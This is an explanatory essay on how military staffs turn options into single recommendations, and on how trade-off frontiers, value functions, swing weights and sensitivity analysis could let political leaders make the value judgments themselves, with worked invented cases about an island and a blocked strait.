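# Presenting trade-off frontiers and sensitivity analyses to political leaders instead of single military recommendations

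## How military advice becomes a single recommendation

When a government considers using force, the *political leader*, an elected or appointed civilian, has the authority to decide, but military officers write the plans. Each complete plan is a *course of action*, or option. A military staff normally develops several, compares them and sends forward the one it thinks best. A *single recommendation* is advice that names one option as best without showing what it gives up compared with the others.

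One option for using force is seldom better than another in every respect. One plan may lead to fewer deaths but carry a higher risk of a wider war, while another keeps the support of allies but takes months longer. Anyone who recommends a single plan has decided, perhaps without noticing, how many lives a smaller chance of escalation is worth. Decision analysts, who study choices between options with different strengths, have methods that let the leader make that judgment instead. An analyst can chart what each option gains and loses, ask the leader which sacrifices would be acceptable, and recalculate the result to see which disagreements would change it. Whether these methods help a leader in a crisis is a separate, empirical question.

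### From guidance to options

Planning is supposed to start with guidance from civilians. In *Towards a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance*, Friend and Karlin (2020) say that full guidance would include a handful of goals in order of priority, the resources civilians will commit to them, the risk they will accept, and what they are prepared to forgo. Officers often complain that they get much less. In 2015 the director of the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff that serves the most senior US officers, told a group of defense fellows, "We want objectives, they want options." Officers wait for clear guidance before they plan in earnest, while civilians wait for realistic options before they settle on guidance. Friend and Karlin use Janine Davidson's term for this problem, a "chicken-and-egg dilemma".

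Even complete guidance would leave a gap, because an order of priority doesn't specify how much of one goal to give up for another. If a president ranks avoiding a wider war above saving lives, the staff still doesn't know whether to accept fifty extra deaths or five thousand to reduce the risk of that war by one percentage point. Somebody has to choose that number, usually whoever is comparing the options.

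The US Army's version of that work is the military decision-making process. The staff first analyzes the mission and drafts the criteria it will later use to judge its plans. It then develops courses of action and war-games them, with the intelligence officer playing the enemy commander. Finally, the staff compares the courses of action and briefs the commander, who chooses one. The Army's *FM 6-0* (2016), a field manual for commanders and staffs, details the procedure. The Army has since moved its planning doctrine to another manual, FM 5-0 (Stenson, *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, 2022). *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), an Army paper on planning for large-scale combat, cites a November 2024 edition of FM 5-0.

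The Army writes this doctrine for its own units, and the president does not approve its tables. Plans for the president come up through the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations around the world. *Joint Planning*, the doctrine for those commands, requires them to provide multiple feasible options for decisions by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense. But the staff may still have done all the weighing of those options before the leader sees them, and the Army's table shows most clearly how that weighing is done.

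### The decision matrix

The table is called a decision matrix. In the Army's sample, a staff compares two courses of action on five criteria: simplicity, maneuver, fires (artillery and other strikes), civil control (keeping order among the local population) and mass (concentrating combat power). The staff ranks the plans on each criterion, 1 for the better plan and 2 for the worse. It then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds up each plan's row, and the plan with the lowest total is preferred.

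| | Simplicity (weight 1) | Maneuver (weight 2) | Fires (weight 1) | Civil control (weight 1) | Mass (weight 2) | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course of action 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Course of action 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Course of action 2 wins by a point. The chief of staff proposes the weights, and the commander adjusts or approves them. If the commander cares more about civil control and raises its weight from 1 to 2, the plans tie at 12. If the weight rises to 3, course of action 1 wins by 13 to 14, even though nothing about the enemy, the terrain or the plans has changed.

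An article in the Army Chemical Review (2016), a professional journal for Army chemical officers, contains an even simpler example. Two plans each rank first on one criterion and second on the other, so their unweighted totals are equal. Doubling the weight of one criterion makes plan A win by 4 to 5, since the lower total is better, while doubling the other makes plan B win by the same margin. The article treats the first weighting as correct and the second as a mistake. That is reasonable if everyone already agrees which criterion matters more, but the table can't resolve a disagreement about it.

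Ranking plans also hides how much they differ. A plan ranks second whether it would lead to ten more deaths than its rival or ten thousand more.

The Army acknowledges much of this in its manual, which tells planners to "carefully avoid reaching conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights" and adds that comparing plans criterion by criterion is probably more useful than comparing totals. It also notes that people's views on the weights often shift once they look closely at the plans, which can change which plan wins. The commander is free to ignore the result. By contrast, Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison*, a training page on the unweighted form of the table, presents the ranking as a way to minimize "perceptual bias and intuitive insight", with the lowest total as the favored plan.

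Despite its warnings, the U.S. Army manual still requires the staff to recommend one plan. If the staff can't agree, the chief of staff decides which plan to recommend. At the briefing, the commander also hears the assumptions, the war-game results, the advantages and risks of each plan, and any serious disagreement within the staff. The manual's list of briefing contents does not include the weights, or which plan would have won under different ones. This omission matters more for a political leader several levels up, who never saw the weights, than for a commander who approved them earlier.

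Staffs often do less than doctrine describes. Harrell writes that in most of the Army's large command exercises, divisions skip the war-gaming step and publish a plan that is still only a concept. He also considers it unrealistic for a division in combat to run the whole process every day, especially for several courses of action. Doctrine allows a commander who is very short of time to order just one. When staffs do produce three, two may be padding. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the process, describes staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)", meaning the course of action the commander already wanted plus two that nobody intends to use. He objects mainly because a serious runner-up can serve as a backup plan or a deception.

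### Where the political judgments enter

Recommendations to political leaders rest on unstated assumptions, which are easier to see in an invented case. In this one, a hostile state has seized an island from an ally, and the staff has three ways to respond. The leader's two *objectives* are fewer deaths and a lower chance of a wider war.

| Option | Expected deaths | Chance of a wider war |
|---|---|---|
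| Blockade | 100 | 12% |
| Landing | 600 | 7% |
| Air strikes | 650 | 9% |

Someone chose those two columns and could have added a third for allied support. The deaths could also include or exclude enemy conscripts. The Army's sample criteria suit a division commander, but none of them covers escalation or allies. Brender goes further in his own method for choosing between plans, telling planners to avoid anything they can't quantify, such as public sentiment. That may be sensible tactically, but for an elected leader it removes a factor that could decide whether the war is sustainable.

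Someone also chose the rows. They form the *option set*, which is everything the leader sees together, and here it leaves out not acting. Suppose the staff had also dropped the blockade because the ships were busy elsewhere, even though the president could have moved them. The landing would then beat the air strikes on both counts, and there would seem to be no dilemma. Cartwright (2015), a retired Marine general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, writes in *Best Military Advice* that planners discard many possible courses of action because of assumptions about resources that civilian leaders could have changed.

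The 7 percent in the table is a guess about how a foreign government will react, though it looks like a fact. If the true figure is 11 percent, the landing would result in five hundred more deaths than the blockade and be only one percentage point safer. Staffs have to choose a figure without knowing the true one, and whether they lean toward caution or optimism depends partly on which mistake they think would be worse.

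Weights are the most familiar way for planners' value judgments to enter a recommendation. Brender's method always weights risks to the mission above risks to the force (the unit's own troops and equipment), and how much more they count is "completely at the planner's discretion". A planner could reasonably defend that rule, but it is also a judgment about what soldiers' lives are worth, and planners apply it before any civilian sees the result. The same problem arises outside the military. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Weighting Schemes for Evaluating Options for Increasing Bus Capacity*, a teaching case, each group with a stake in a city's bus system can devise weights that put its own favorite option first.

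Ranges are the easiest to miss. To add deaths to percentages, an analyst needs a *value function* for each objective, a rule that turns an outcome into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Suppose the scale runs from 1,000 to zero for deaths and from 20 percent to zero for the chance of a wider war. The blockade then scores 0.9 on deaths and 0.4 on war, while the landing scores 0.4 and 0.65. With equal weights, the blockade wins, 0.65 to 0.525. If a cautious analyst stretches the scale for deaths to 5,000 in case things go badly, the blockade's score on deaths rises to 0.98 and the landing's to 0.88. With the same equal weights, the landing now wins, 0.765 to 0.69.

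Equal weights mean different things on the two scales because the weights in such a sum are *swing weights*. Each one is the importance of moving an objective from the worst end of its stated range to the best. On the first scale, equal weights make a thousand lives worth twenty percentage points of risk, or 50 deaths per point. On the stretched scale, they imply 250 deaths per point. This figure is the *exchange rate*, the amount of one objective that is worth one unit of another under a given set of weights. A leader can dispute an exchange rate much more easily than the statement that "both objectives were weighted equally", which sounds fair but could imply almost any exchange rate.

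### The dispute over "best military advice"

American officers call what they owe civilian leaders "best military advice." In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why “Best Military Advice” is Bad for the Military* (2018), James Golby, then an Army major, and Mara Karlin, a professor and former senior Pentagon official, describe the phrase as a "problematic construct" and worry that younger officers in particular will come to see it as the ideal. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, lists their five objections: the phrase implies that military views are superior to civilian ones, turns a recommendation into an ultimatum, makes military means less useful for political ends, narrows civilians' options, and ignores bureaucratic politics. Golby and Karlin also find no basis for the phrase in statute or military doctrine. The National Defense University assigns the article in its Capstone course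 for new generals and admirals.

Cartwright uses the phrase himself but makes much the same complaint. He writes that planners settle on one course of action too early and then try to make every alternative "appear to fall short of the mark", which limits civilians' choices. Because the decision to use force is political and a president has to coordinate it with diplomacy and the other instruments of government, Cartwright wants officers to bring a range of alternatives that can survive a change in political conditions. *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017) disputes the belief, which goes back to the political scientist Samuel Huntington, that civilians must trust officers and leave them alone in their own domain. It argues that officers have to earn such autonomy continually and that their advice must change as the politics do.

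There is a serious case for a single recommendation. Leaders employ generals for their judgment, and Cartwright himself describes the job as giving civilians the officers' best professional judgments. A president who asks "what would you do?" and gets a chart has some reason to be dissatisfied. A menu can also let the staff avoid responsibility. If the operation fails, they can point out that the president picked it, although the president was the person in the room least able to tell whether the 7 percent figure was reliable. Finally, many of the weights in a military comparison are technical. Soldiers should judge how far simplicity or mass improves a plan's chance of success, and a politician who insisted on setting those weights would probably make the plan worse.

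That last point suggests a division of labor in which officers weigh the means and leaders weigh the ends. This is a good rule of thumb, but means and ends overlap. Friend and Karlin cite studies of wartime presidents in which the politics of using force affect the ways and means of a campaign as much as its goals. Whether to bomb from high altitude, for example, is a technical choice, but it becomes political if it shifts casualties from pilots to villagers. Still, the two camps are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. One of Golby and Karlin's objections is to recommendations that harden into ultimatums, not to recommendations themselves. An officer can say "I would choose the landing" and also explain its disadvantages compared with the blockade.

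The case for deferring to experts assumes that the leader can question them, and AI planners weaken that assumption. A commander who doubts a weight can ask the chief of staff where it came from. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-support systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, and notes that developers have moved from writing the rules by hand to training the systems on data. Some designs keep their weights where a person can find them. Maathuis's *Multi-Agent System for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, for example, uses a formal weighting procedure. In other designs, the balance between lives and escalation may be set in an objective function, the formula the program is designed to maximize, which a contractor may have written years before the crisis. Or the balance may have formed in training, spread across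 a vast number of learned parameters, and then no officer chose it, so none can explain the choice. AI can also enter the process early, during mission analysis, when a staff first drafts its criteria. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's staff college in which two students with AI agents did the mission analysis that a staff of fourteen did by hand.

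### Four remedies

Analysts have four main ways to let leaders weigh the trade-offs themselves, and the island case shows how these methods differ.

To make a *frontier display*, the analyst first removes every *dominated option*, meaning one that another option equals or beats on every objective and beats on at least one. The air strikes are dominated because the landing beats them on both objectives. The remaining options form the *trade-off frontier*, also called the Pareto frontier after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, where gaining on one objective means losing on another. The leader sees the blockade and the landing side by side, along with the trade-off between them, which is 500 more deaths for five points less risk of a wider war. The analyst can draw the frontier without deciding how much weight each objective deserves.

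*Multi-objective scoring* still gives each option a single total, but it corrects the arithmetic by replacing ranks with value functions, which account for the size of the differences between options. The analyst states the ranges and swing weights openly, so others can challenge the political judgments behind them.

*Value elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting those weights from the person who decides. The analyst might ask how many deaths the leader would accept to lower the chance of a wider war by one percentage point. Compared with the blockade, the landing causes 100 more deaths for each point by which it lowers that chance, so a leader who answers 40 should prefer the blockade and one who answers 150 should prefer the landing. If the leader receives a single recommendation, somebody on the staff has already answered this awful question.

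*Sensitivity analysis* means recalculating the result with different weights, estimates or assumptions to see whether it holds. Its most useful product is the *flip point*, the value at which the top-ranked option changes. For the exchange rate, the flip point is the same 100 deaths per point, and a leader who is sure of being well above or below it doesn't need an exact figure. Estimates have flip points too. For the leader who would accept 150 deaths per point, the landing ranks first only while its chance of starting a wider war is below about 8.7 percent. The staff estimated 7 percent, so this leader would do better to question the intelligence officer about that estimate than to keep reconsidering the weights.

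## Theory: what a trade-off frontier shows and what a weighted score hides

With two objectives and two surviving options, as in the island case, a leader can see the trade-off almost without help. A third objective makes this much harder. In another invented case, a hostile state has blocked a strait used by oil tankers, and the staff has five plans for reopening it. The deaths in the table are those in the operation itself. Deaths in a wider war are counted in the escalation column, to avoid counting them twice.

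| Option | Expected deaths | Chance of escalation | Allies in support (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Air strikes | 200 | 30% | 4 |
| B. Escorted convoys | 600 | 10% | 9 |
| C. Distant blockade | 400 | 15% | 5 |
| D. Ground raid | 700 | 35% | 5 |
| E. Strikes with escorts | 450 | 22% | 6 |

The ground raid is easy to rule out. Compared with the distant blockade, it costs 300 more lives and more than doubles the chance of escalation, and the same number of allies support it. So C dominates D. (B and E dominate it too.)

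None of the other four options can be ruled out this way. The air strikes have the fewest deaths, and the convoys have the lowest risk of escalation and the most allies. The blockade has a lower risk of escalation than the strikes and fewer deaths than the convoys. Option E has more deaths and a higher risk of escalation than the blockade, and stays on the frontier only because it has a sixth ally.

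*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026), a paper on software for problems with several objectives, gives the formal definition. Let zᵢ(x) be plan x's value on objective i, with the sign reversed where necessary so that higher is better. A plan x* is efficient if there is no feasible plan x with zᵢ(x) ≥ zᵢ(x*) for every i and zⱼ(x) > zⱼ(x*) for at least one j. The outcomes of the efficient plans make up the frontier.

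Two leaders who disagree completely about how many lives an ally is worth should both reject the ground raid, provided that the three columns cover everything they care about. An option can look dominated only because a column is missing. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), written for the British civil service, compares six options for a crisis response center in a worked example and finds that two are dominated. It warns against dropping them yet, because the table doesn't include cost. The ground raid might deserve the same caution. If it destroyed the missile batteries on the shore, the strait could stay open for years, while the convoys would work only as long as they kept sailing. With a fourth column for how long the strait stays open, the raid could be back on the frontier.

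### The prices inside a weighted score

The frontier leaves the leader with four plans, and many leaders will want fewer. The usual way to get down to one is the additive value model:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Each v is a plan's score from 0 to 1 on one objective, and each w is a swing weight. The weights sum to 1. For the strait, we assume straight-line scales that run from 1,000 deaths to none, from a 40 percent chance of escalation to zero, and from no allies to ten.

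*Multiple Objective Decision Making* (Wall and MacKenzie 2015), a Naval Postgraduate School textbook chapter on defense spending, explains how to obtain the weights. The decision maker imagines a plan that is as bad as possible on every objective, then considers improving one objective at a time from worst to best. The most valuable of these swings gets 100 points, and the decision maker rates the others against it. Suppose the leader gives 100 to saving a thousand lives, 60 to eliminating a 40 percent chance of escalation, and 40 to going from no allies to ten. Dividing each rating by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

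| Option | Deaths (0.5) | Escalation (0.3) | Allies (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B. Escorted convoys | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.605 |
| C. Distant blockade | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.588 |
| A. Air strikes | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.555 |
| E. Strikes with escorts | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.530 |
| D. Ground raid | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.288 |

The convoys score highest, with a lead of 0.017. A briefing that gave only the last column would look precise, but the leader would have almost no way to challenge it or to tell what that lead means. The Government Analysis Function warns that the zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The convoys' score is more than twice the ground raid's, but this doesn't mean the convoys are twice as good.

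The differences are easier to understand when converted into lives. Deaths have a weight of 0.5 over a range of 1,000, so each death lowers the score by 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0005. Each percentage point of escalation risk lowers it by 0.3 ÷ 40, or 0.0075, and each ally raises it by 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.02. Dividing the last two figures by 0.0005 shows that one point of escalation risk counts as much as 15 deaths, and one ally offsets 40 deaths.

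With those values, anyone can check the result by hand. The convoys lead to 200 more deaths than the blockade, but they reduce the risk by five points, worth 75 lives, and bring in four more allies, worth 160. These benefits are worth 235 lives, so the convoys score better by the equivalent of 35 lives. A leader may find this grotesque, or may think an ally is worth ten lives at most, and either reaction is useful.

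An analyst can also use weights to explore the frontier without claiming they are correct. *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977), the proceedings of an international workshop on these methods, describes an exchange in which the analyst tries some weights and shows the decision maker the best plan under them, and the rates at which the objectives trade off at that point on the frontier. The decision maker then says which way to move, if at all. In the strait case, for instance, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would put the blockade first, at an exchange rate of 20 deaths per point of risk and 20 deaths per ally.

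### When it is legitimate to add

An additive score assumes that the rates at which objectives trade off against each other stay the same everywhere. The technical condition, *mutual preferential independence*, is that how someone trades off any group of objectives must not depend on the levels of the others. With three or more objectives, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds, a result usually cited from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook.

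It could easily fail in the strait. When the chance of a wider war is 10 percent, an ally's support would be mostly diplomatic, and the leader might accept 40 deaths to gain it. At 35 percent, the same ally might have to help fight that war, and the leader might accept 100. The score would treat the ally as worth 40 deaths in both cases. As a practical test, the Government Analysis Function suggests listening for "it depends" when people answer questions about trade-offs. Analysts shouldn't ignore that answer. They can often fix the problem by redefining the objectives, which is usually simpler than changing the formula.

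Even when an additive value function exists, analysts may not find it with the usual questions. Smith and Dyer (2021) present this as an argument between themselves in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. The argument began over a 1998 US Air Force study that scored 43 system concepts on 134 attributes. Smith thought preferential independence was enough to justify the additive model. Dyer replied that it guarantees only that a correct set of value functions exists, and that analysts normally construct theirs by asking about one objective at a time, for instance which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best.

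Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. These preferences meet the independence condition because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. This person would naturally say that 0.6 is halfway between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, but the correct halfway point for the additive model is about 0.447. An analyst who uses 0.6 gets a function that may rank the options wrongly, even though everyone answered honestly.

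The shortcut is valid only under a further condition, *difference independence*: an improvement on one objective must be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer point out that many published applications rely on this condition without mentioning it. The alternative is to ask about two objectives at once, but almost nobody does because the questions are so hard to answer.

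The straight-line scales also assume that the fall from 40 to 30 percent is worth exactly as much as the fall from 10 percent to zero, which a leader who wants certainty of peace would dispute. An expected number of deaths doesn't show the spread around it. Six hundred expected deaths could mean that about 600 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1 percent chance of losing 60,000. Value functions don't capture a leader's attitude to that difference, so an analyst would need utility functions, which are built by asking people to choose between gambles and sure things. The Government Analysis Function recommends this more demanding method when the stakes are high and attitudes to risk matter.

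### A compromise that no weights select

Option E, the strikes with escorts, came fourth. No choice of weights would put it first, even though it is on the frontier.

The reason is that the midpoint between the air strikes and the convoys beats E on every objective. The midpoint has 400 deaths, a 20 percent chance of escalation and 6.5 allies, while E has 450 deaths, 22 percent and 6 allies. On straight-line scales, the midpoint's score is the average of the two options' scores, whatever the weights. E scores below that average, so at least one of the two options always beats it. With the original weights, the average is 0.58 and E scores 0.53.

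*An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves the general result that if a mixture of other efficient options dominates an efficient option, that option loses under every set of positive weights. Mathematicians call such options *unsupported*. In problems built from whole-number choices, such as how many ships to send, most efficient solutions may be unsupported, according to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019).

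A leader who cares only about averages should prefer tossing a coin between A and B to choosing E, because the coin would give, on average, exactly that midpoint. But the coin would deliver either four allies or nine, never 6.5, and that matters if the leader has thresholds to meet. Suppose the operation needs approval from a majority of the ten allies, and the leader also believes that the public will turn against it after 500 deaths. Only E meets both conditions, and the coin would always fail one of them.

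A skilled analyst could make E rank first by changing the value function. If support from fewer than six allies scores 0 and support from six or more scores 1, weights of 0.4 for deaths, 0.1 for escalation and 0.5 for allies give E 0.765 and the convoys 0.735. But the analyst would have to know about the vote beforehand. If the staff scored the plans on straight-line scales and sent up the best three, the leader would never see E and might never mention the vote. A display of the frontier shows E before anyone has explained why the leader might want it.

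### Finding the frontier among thousands of plans

Comparing every pair among five plans takes only ten comparisons. But a computer that combines routes, units and timings can generate millions of plans, which makes comparing every pair impractical. Analysts therefore need ways to search for the frontier without listing every plan.

The simplest method is to choose some weights, find the best plan, change the weights and repeat. If all the weights are positive, every plan found this way is efficient. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, gives the condition under which this method can find the whole frontier: the set of outcomes that plans can match or beat must be convex. In a convex set, the straight line between any two outcomes stays inside the set. The set in the strait example is not convex, because no plan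 matches or beats the midpoint between A and B. An analyst will not find E there by varying the weights, however finely.

The *epsilon-constraint method* avoids this problem. The analyst picks one objective to optimize and sets limits on the others, then varies those limits to trace the frontier. For the strait, the analyst might minimize the chance of escalation with no more than 500 deaths and at least six allies, which selects E. Politicians often talk in limits of this kind. Bell and colleagues describe the equivalent in studies of public spending, where a staff gives policymakers several sets of targets, each with the lowest cost of meeting it. But a limit can also conceal a trade-off. A cap of 500 deaths excludes a plan with 501 even if that plan would halve the risk of war, so the analyst has to show what happens when the limit moves.

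For very large problems, analysts often use *evolutionary search*. The program starts with random plans, favors those that the others don't dominate, and combines and alters them to produce new plans. It repeats this cycle many times. *Multi-objective and multi-stage optimisation for force structure design* (Nguyen, Widjaja and Coutts, 2025) describes a tool that uses this approach to help Australian defense planners decide which parts of a force to improve. With just 20 groups of forces and five possible levels of improvement for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and the real problem has a few hundred groups. The tool stops searching after 50,000 evaluations, or sooner if ten cycles in a row bring no improvement. In a demonstration with fictitious data, it returned three candidate options.

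Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a search that examines such a small fraction of the possibilities may not find the true frontier. A leader should therefore understand "nothing dominates this plan" to mean that the program found no plan that dominates it. Nguyen and colleagues also found it difficult to define all the objectives at once, so they split the work into stages with a few objectives each and let the people involved revise their preferences between stages.

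Kewley, Argenta and McGroarty's *Tradeoffs within Representational Behaviors* (2023) compares weighted scoring with a direct search for the frontier on military courses of action. Their software plans for the simulated forces that soldiers train against. In one test, it had to move a unit across a map by a route that was short, well concealed and close to the path in its orders. With equal weights, the 30 best routes were all close variants of the shortest one, so a commander who asked for the top ten would have received essentially the same plan ten times. The next meaningfully different route ranked 987th.

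When they had the software search for undominated routes instead, it found 30 that they considered useful, many with only middling weighted scores. In another test, which placed four units around an enemy position, the plans with high weighted totals tended to sacrifice cover. These were small problems in a simulator, with no political objectives, but they are directly relevant to the three-option briefings that Brender complained about. A weighted search can produce options similar to the throwaways people use to pad a briefing, even when nobody intends it.

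The same work exposed a weakness of frontiers. A standard evolutionary program treated widely separated positions on a large area of flat ground as a single solution because they all scored the same. Kewley and colleagues altered the program to favor plans that differed in their positions as well as their scores, and accepted some that fell slightly short of the frontier. Political leaders also have an interest in variety, because two plans with equal deaths, risk and allied support may strike different places or depend on different governments, and those differences may matter to them.

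A newer option is to search by conversation. In Ceyhan's system, a language model turns requests into weights or limits and passes them to an ordinary optimization program, which finds the plan. In his food delivery example, the objectives are cost and delivery time. The user first asked for an equal balance of the two and got a plan costing €9,000 with an average delivery time of 36 minutes. The user then asked for about 30 minutes and got 34, at a cost of €25,000. That was too expensive for the user, who asked for something in between and got a plan costing €14,000 with an average of 35 minutes.

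Many leaders would like to question a staff this way, but the equal balance in the first answer implied a price for time. The program had rescaled costs of €5,000 to €101,000 and times of 30 to 50 minutes to a common range, so equal weights valued one minute at €4,800. The reply gave the weights as 50 percent but left out that figure. When Ceyhan tried the system on real courier assignments, it sometimes mistranslated preferences, so he wants users to be able to see and correct the settings. A president who asks an AI planner for "a balanced option" would need to be able to do the same.

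### Putting the frontier on a page

The most familiar display is a scatter plot, with one objective on each axis and a dot for every plan. It works very well for two objectives. The leader can quickly see how much the risk falls for each additional death accepted, and where that reduction starts to shrink.

With three objectives, a two-axis plot can mislead. If the staff plots the strait plans by deaths and escalation alone, leaving out allied support, the blockade appears to dominate the strikes with escorts (option E) because it is better on both. A staff trimming inferior plans would then delete option E. Coloring the dots by allied support, or printing the allied-support value beside each one, solves the problem for a handful of plans. A three-dimensional plot is another possibility, though depth is hard to judge on a flat page.

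A *parallel coordinates* chart gives each objective a vertical axis, with the best outcome at the top, and draws each plan as a line across all the axes. If two lines cross, each plan is better than the other on at least one objective. If one line is never below another and is above it somewhere, the first plan dominates the second. The chart can show many objectives, but the order of the axes affects which trade-offs people notice, because crossings between neighboring axes are easiest to see. With fifty plans, the lines become hard to follow. A radar chart, which arranges the same axes like the spokes of a wheel, has similar problems.

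The simplest format is a *consequence table*, like the one that opened the strait case. It doesn't highlight patterns, and dozens of rows would be unreadable. But it keeps the real units, and a cell can hold a few words where a number would mislead. If the leader also wants scores, stacked bars are better than bare totals because they show where each total comes from. The convoys get 0.405 of their 0.605 from low risk and allied support, while the air strikes get 0.4 of their 0.555 from low deaths alone.

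All these displays become less useful as objectives multiply. Wall and MacKenzie find it challenging to compare options on more than three or four attributes, and they give this as a reason for combining the attributes into a single number. Dominance also eliminates fewer plans. If outcomes on different objectives were unrelated, the chance that one given plan dominated another would be one in eight with three objectives, one in 64 with six and one in 1,024 with ten. Nearly every plan would be on the frontier, and the leader would have to choose from almost the full list.

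Someone then has to drop or combine objectives. Kewley and colleagues optimized their unit positions for six objectives and presented three, which is reasonable for a short paper. In a briefing to a president, choosing which objectives to show would be as political as choosing their weights. Combining objectives is usually safer than dropping them, provided the leader can also see the parts separately, for instance deaths split into soldiers, foreign civilians and enemy conscripts. Military planning doesn't yet have a settled way to do this. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) reports software fast enough to support some decisions during a ground battle, but lists how best to group and display its results as an open question.

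### Allies have no natural unit

Allied support is harder to count than deaths, but leaving it out of a weighted score gives it a weight of zero, which is surely wrong. Bell and colleagues warn that ignoring intangibles can seriously distort an analysis. Brender nevertheless advised leaving such factors out, and one could argue that a number for them is worse than none because it looks objective.

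Wall and MacKenzie distinguish *natural measures*, such as a radar's range, from *proxy measures*, which stand in for something harder to observe, and *constructed scales*, whose levels the analyst defines. Their constructed scale for a radar operator's mental load has levels that anyone can check: low is fewer than three signals to attend to, medium is three or four, and high is five or more.

The count of allies in the strait table is a crude proxy, because a small country's statement of support counts as much as a neighbor's offer of airfields. A constructed scale could record how far each ally will go: opposing the operation publicly, staying silent, endorsing it, opening bases and airspace, or sending forces. The leader would then say how much each step is worth. If endorsements add little and access to bases adds a great deal, the air strikes' four allies might be worth more than the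 convoys' nine.

The levels still involve judgment, so the objection doesn't disappear. But the scale separates forecasts from preferences. Diplomats can estimate what an ally will do, and the leader can decide how much it matters. When people simply rate an option's "alliance impact" at 70 out of 100, nobody can tell whether the rating is a forecast or a preference. The Government Analysis Function insists that experts who supply performance figures shouldn't express preferences while doing so.

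### The points are estimates

The strait table puts the chance of escalation at 22 percent for E and 15 percent for C, a difference that an intelligence service is very unlikely to be able to detect. Drawing a sharp frontier through such estimates overstates their precision.

The natural remedy is to draw ranges instead of dots. If the staff believes the blockade would cause 300 to 500 deaths, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of escalation, it can replace the dot with a rectangle. Suppose the ranges for the ground raid are 550 to 900 deaths and 25 to 45 percent. The two rectangles don't touch, so the raid is still worse on both counts anywhere within those ranges. But some conclusions are fragile. If one wavering ally stops supporting option E, it is left with five supporters, and the blockade dominates it. Analysts can also find the flip points, the values at which a conclusion changes.

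Bands help less when all the estimates come from the same faulty model. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, studied how many defending drones it takes to protect a valuable ship or other unit from a swarm. In the simplest model, a drone that had almost certainly been destroyed still repelled attackers. The optimization program produced plans that relied on these lost drones, which the researchers call "ghost herding". As a result, the whole curve relating the number of defenders to the unit's chance of survival was too optimistic.

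Varying the inputs to that model wouldn't have revealed the problem, because destroyed drones would have kept their influence in every run. Walton and colleagues found it by testing the plans in random simulations that removed drones once they were destroyed. Models that reduced a drone's influence as its chance of survival fell came much closer to those results. Such errors are a particular danger with optimized frontiers, because a program that searches for the highest-scoring plans will tend to find the ones its model overrates. A second model built by different people is a better check than wider uncertainty bands around the first model's results.

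### The missing row

All five plans for the strait use military force. Suppose the staff adds a sixth row for no military action, with 20 deaths among stranded crews, a 5 percent chance of escalation and seven allies in support. This option dominates A, C, D and E on those three columns. With the original weights, it scores 0.893, far ahead of the convoys.

That result is absurd if the strait stays closed, and it shows that the table lacks a column for each option's chance of reopening the strait. Nobody needed that column while every plan was assumed to succeed, but inaction can't be compared fairly without it. Adding it would also force the staff to say how likely each military plan is to work.

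A staff that leaves out the sixth row has therefore already decided that a closed strait is worse than hundreds of deaths and a substantial risk of war. The leader may well agree, but this is a larger political judgment than any of the weights. Wall and MacKenzie list "do nothing" first among their four radar options and give it figures like the other three. Bell and colleagues observe that doing nothing is often a way of doing something, and that acting tomorrow may differ from acting today. So waiting two weeks while envoys negotiate is a separate option from never acting, and needs its own estimates of the deaths it would lead to and the allies it would keep.

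## Theory: finding the weights and estimates that flip a recommendation

In the strait case, the convoys' narrow lead over the blockade depends on the leader's ratings of 100, 60 and 40 for deaths, escalation and allies. Few people have opinions that precise. If the leader had said 100, 50 and 30, the blockade would have won.

### Deriving a flip point

The simplest test varies one weight. Let w be the weight on deaths, and keep the rest divided between escalation and allies in the original ratio of 3 to 2, so that they get 0.6(1 − w) and 0.4(1 − w). With the convoys' scores of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90, their total is

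0.40w + 0.75 × 0.6(1 − w) + 0.90 × 0.4(1 − w) = 0.81 − 0.41w

The same calculation gives 0.575 + 0.025w for the blockade and 0.31 + 0.49w for the air strikes. The other two plans never come first.

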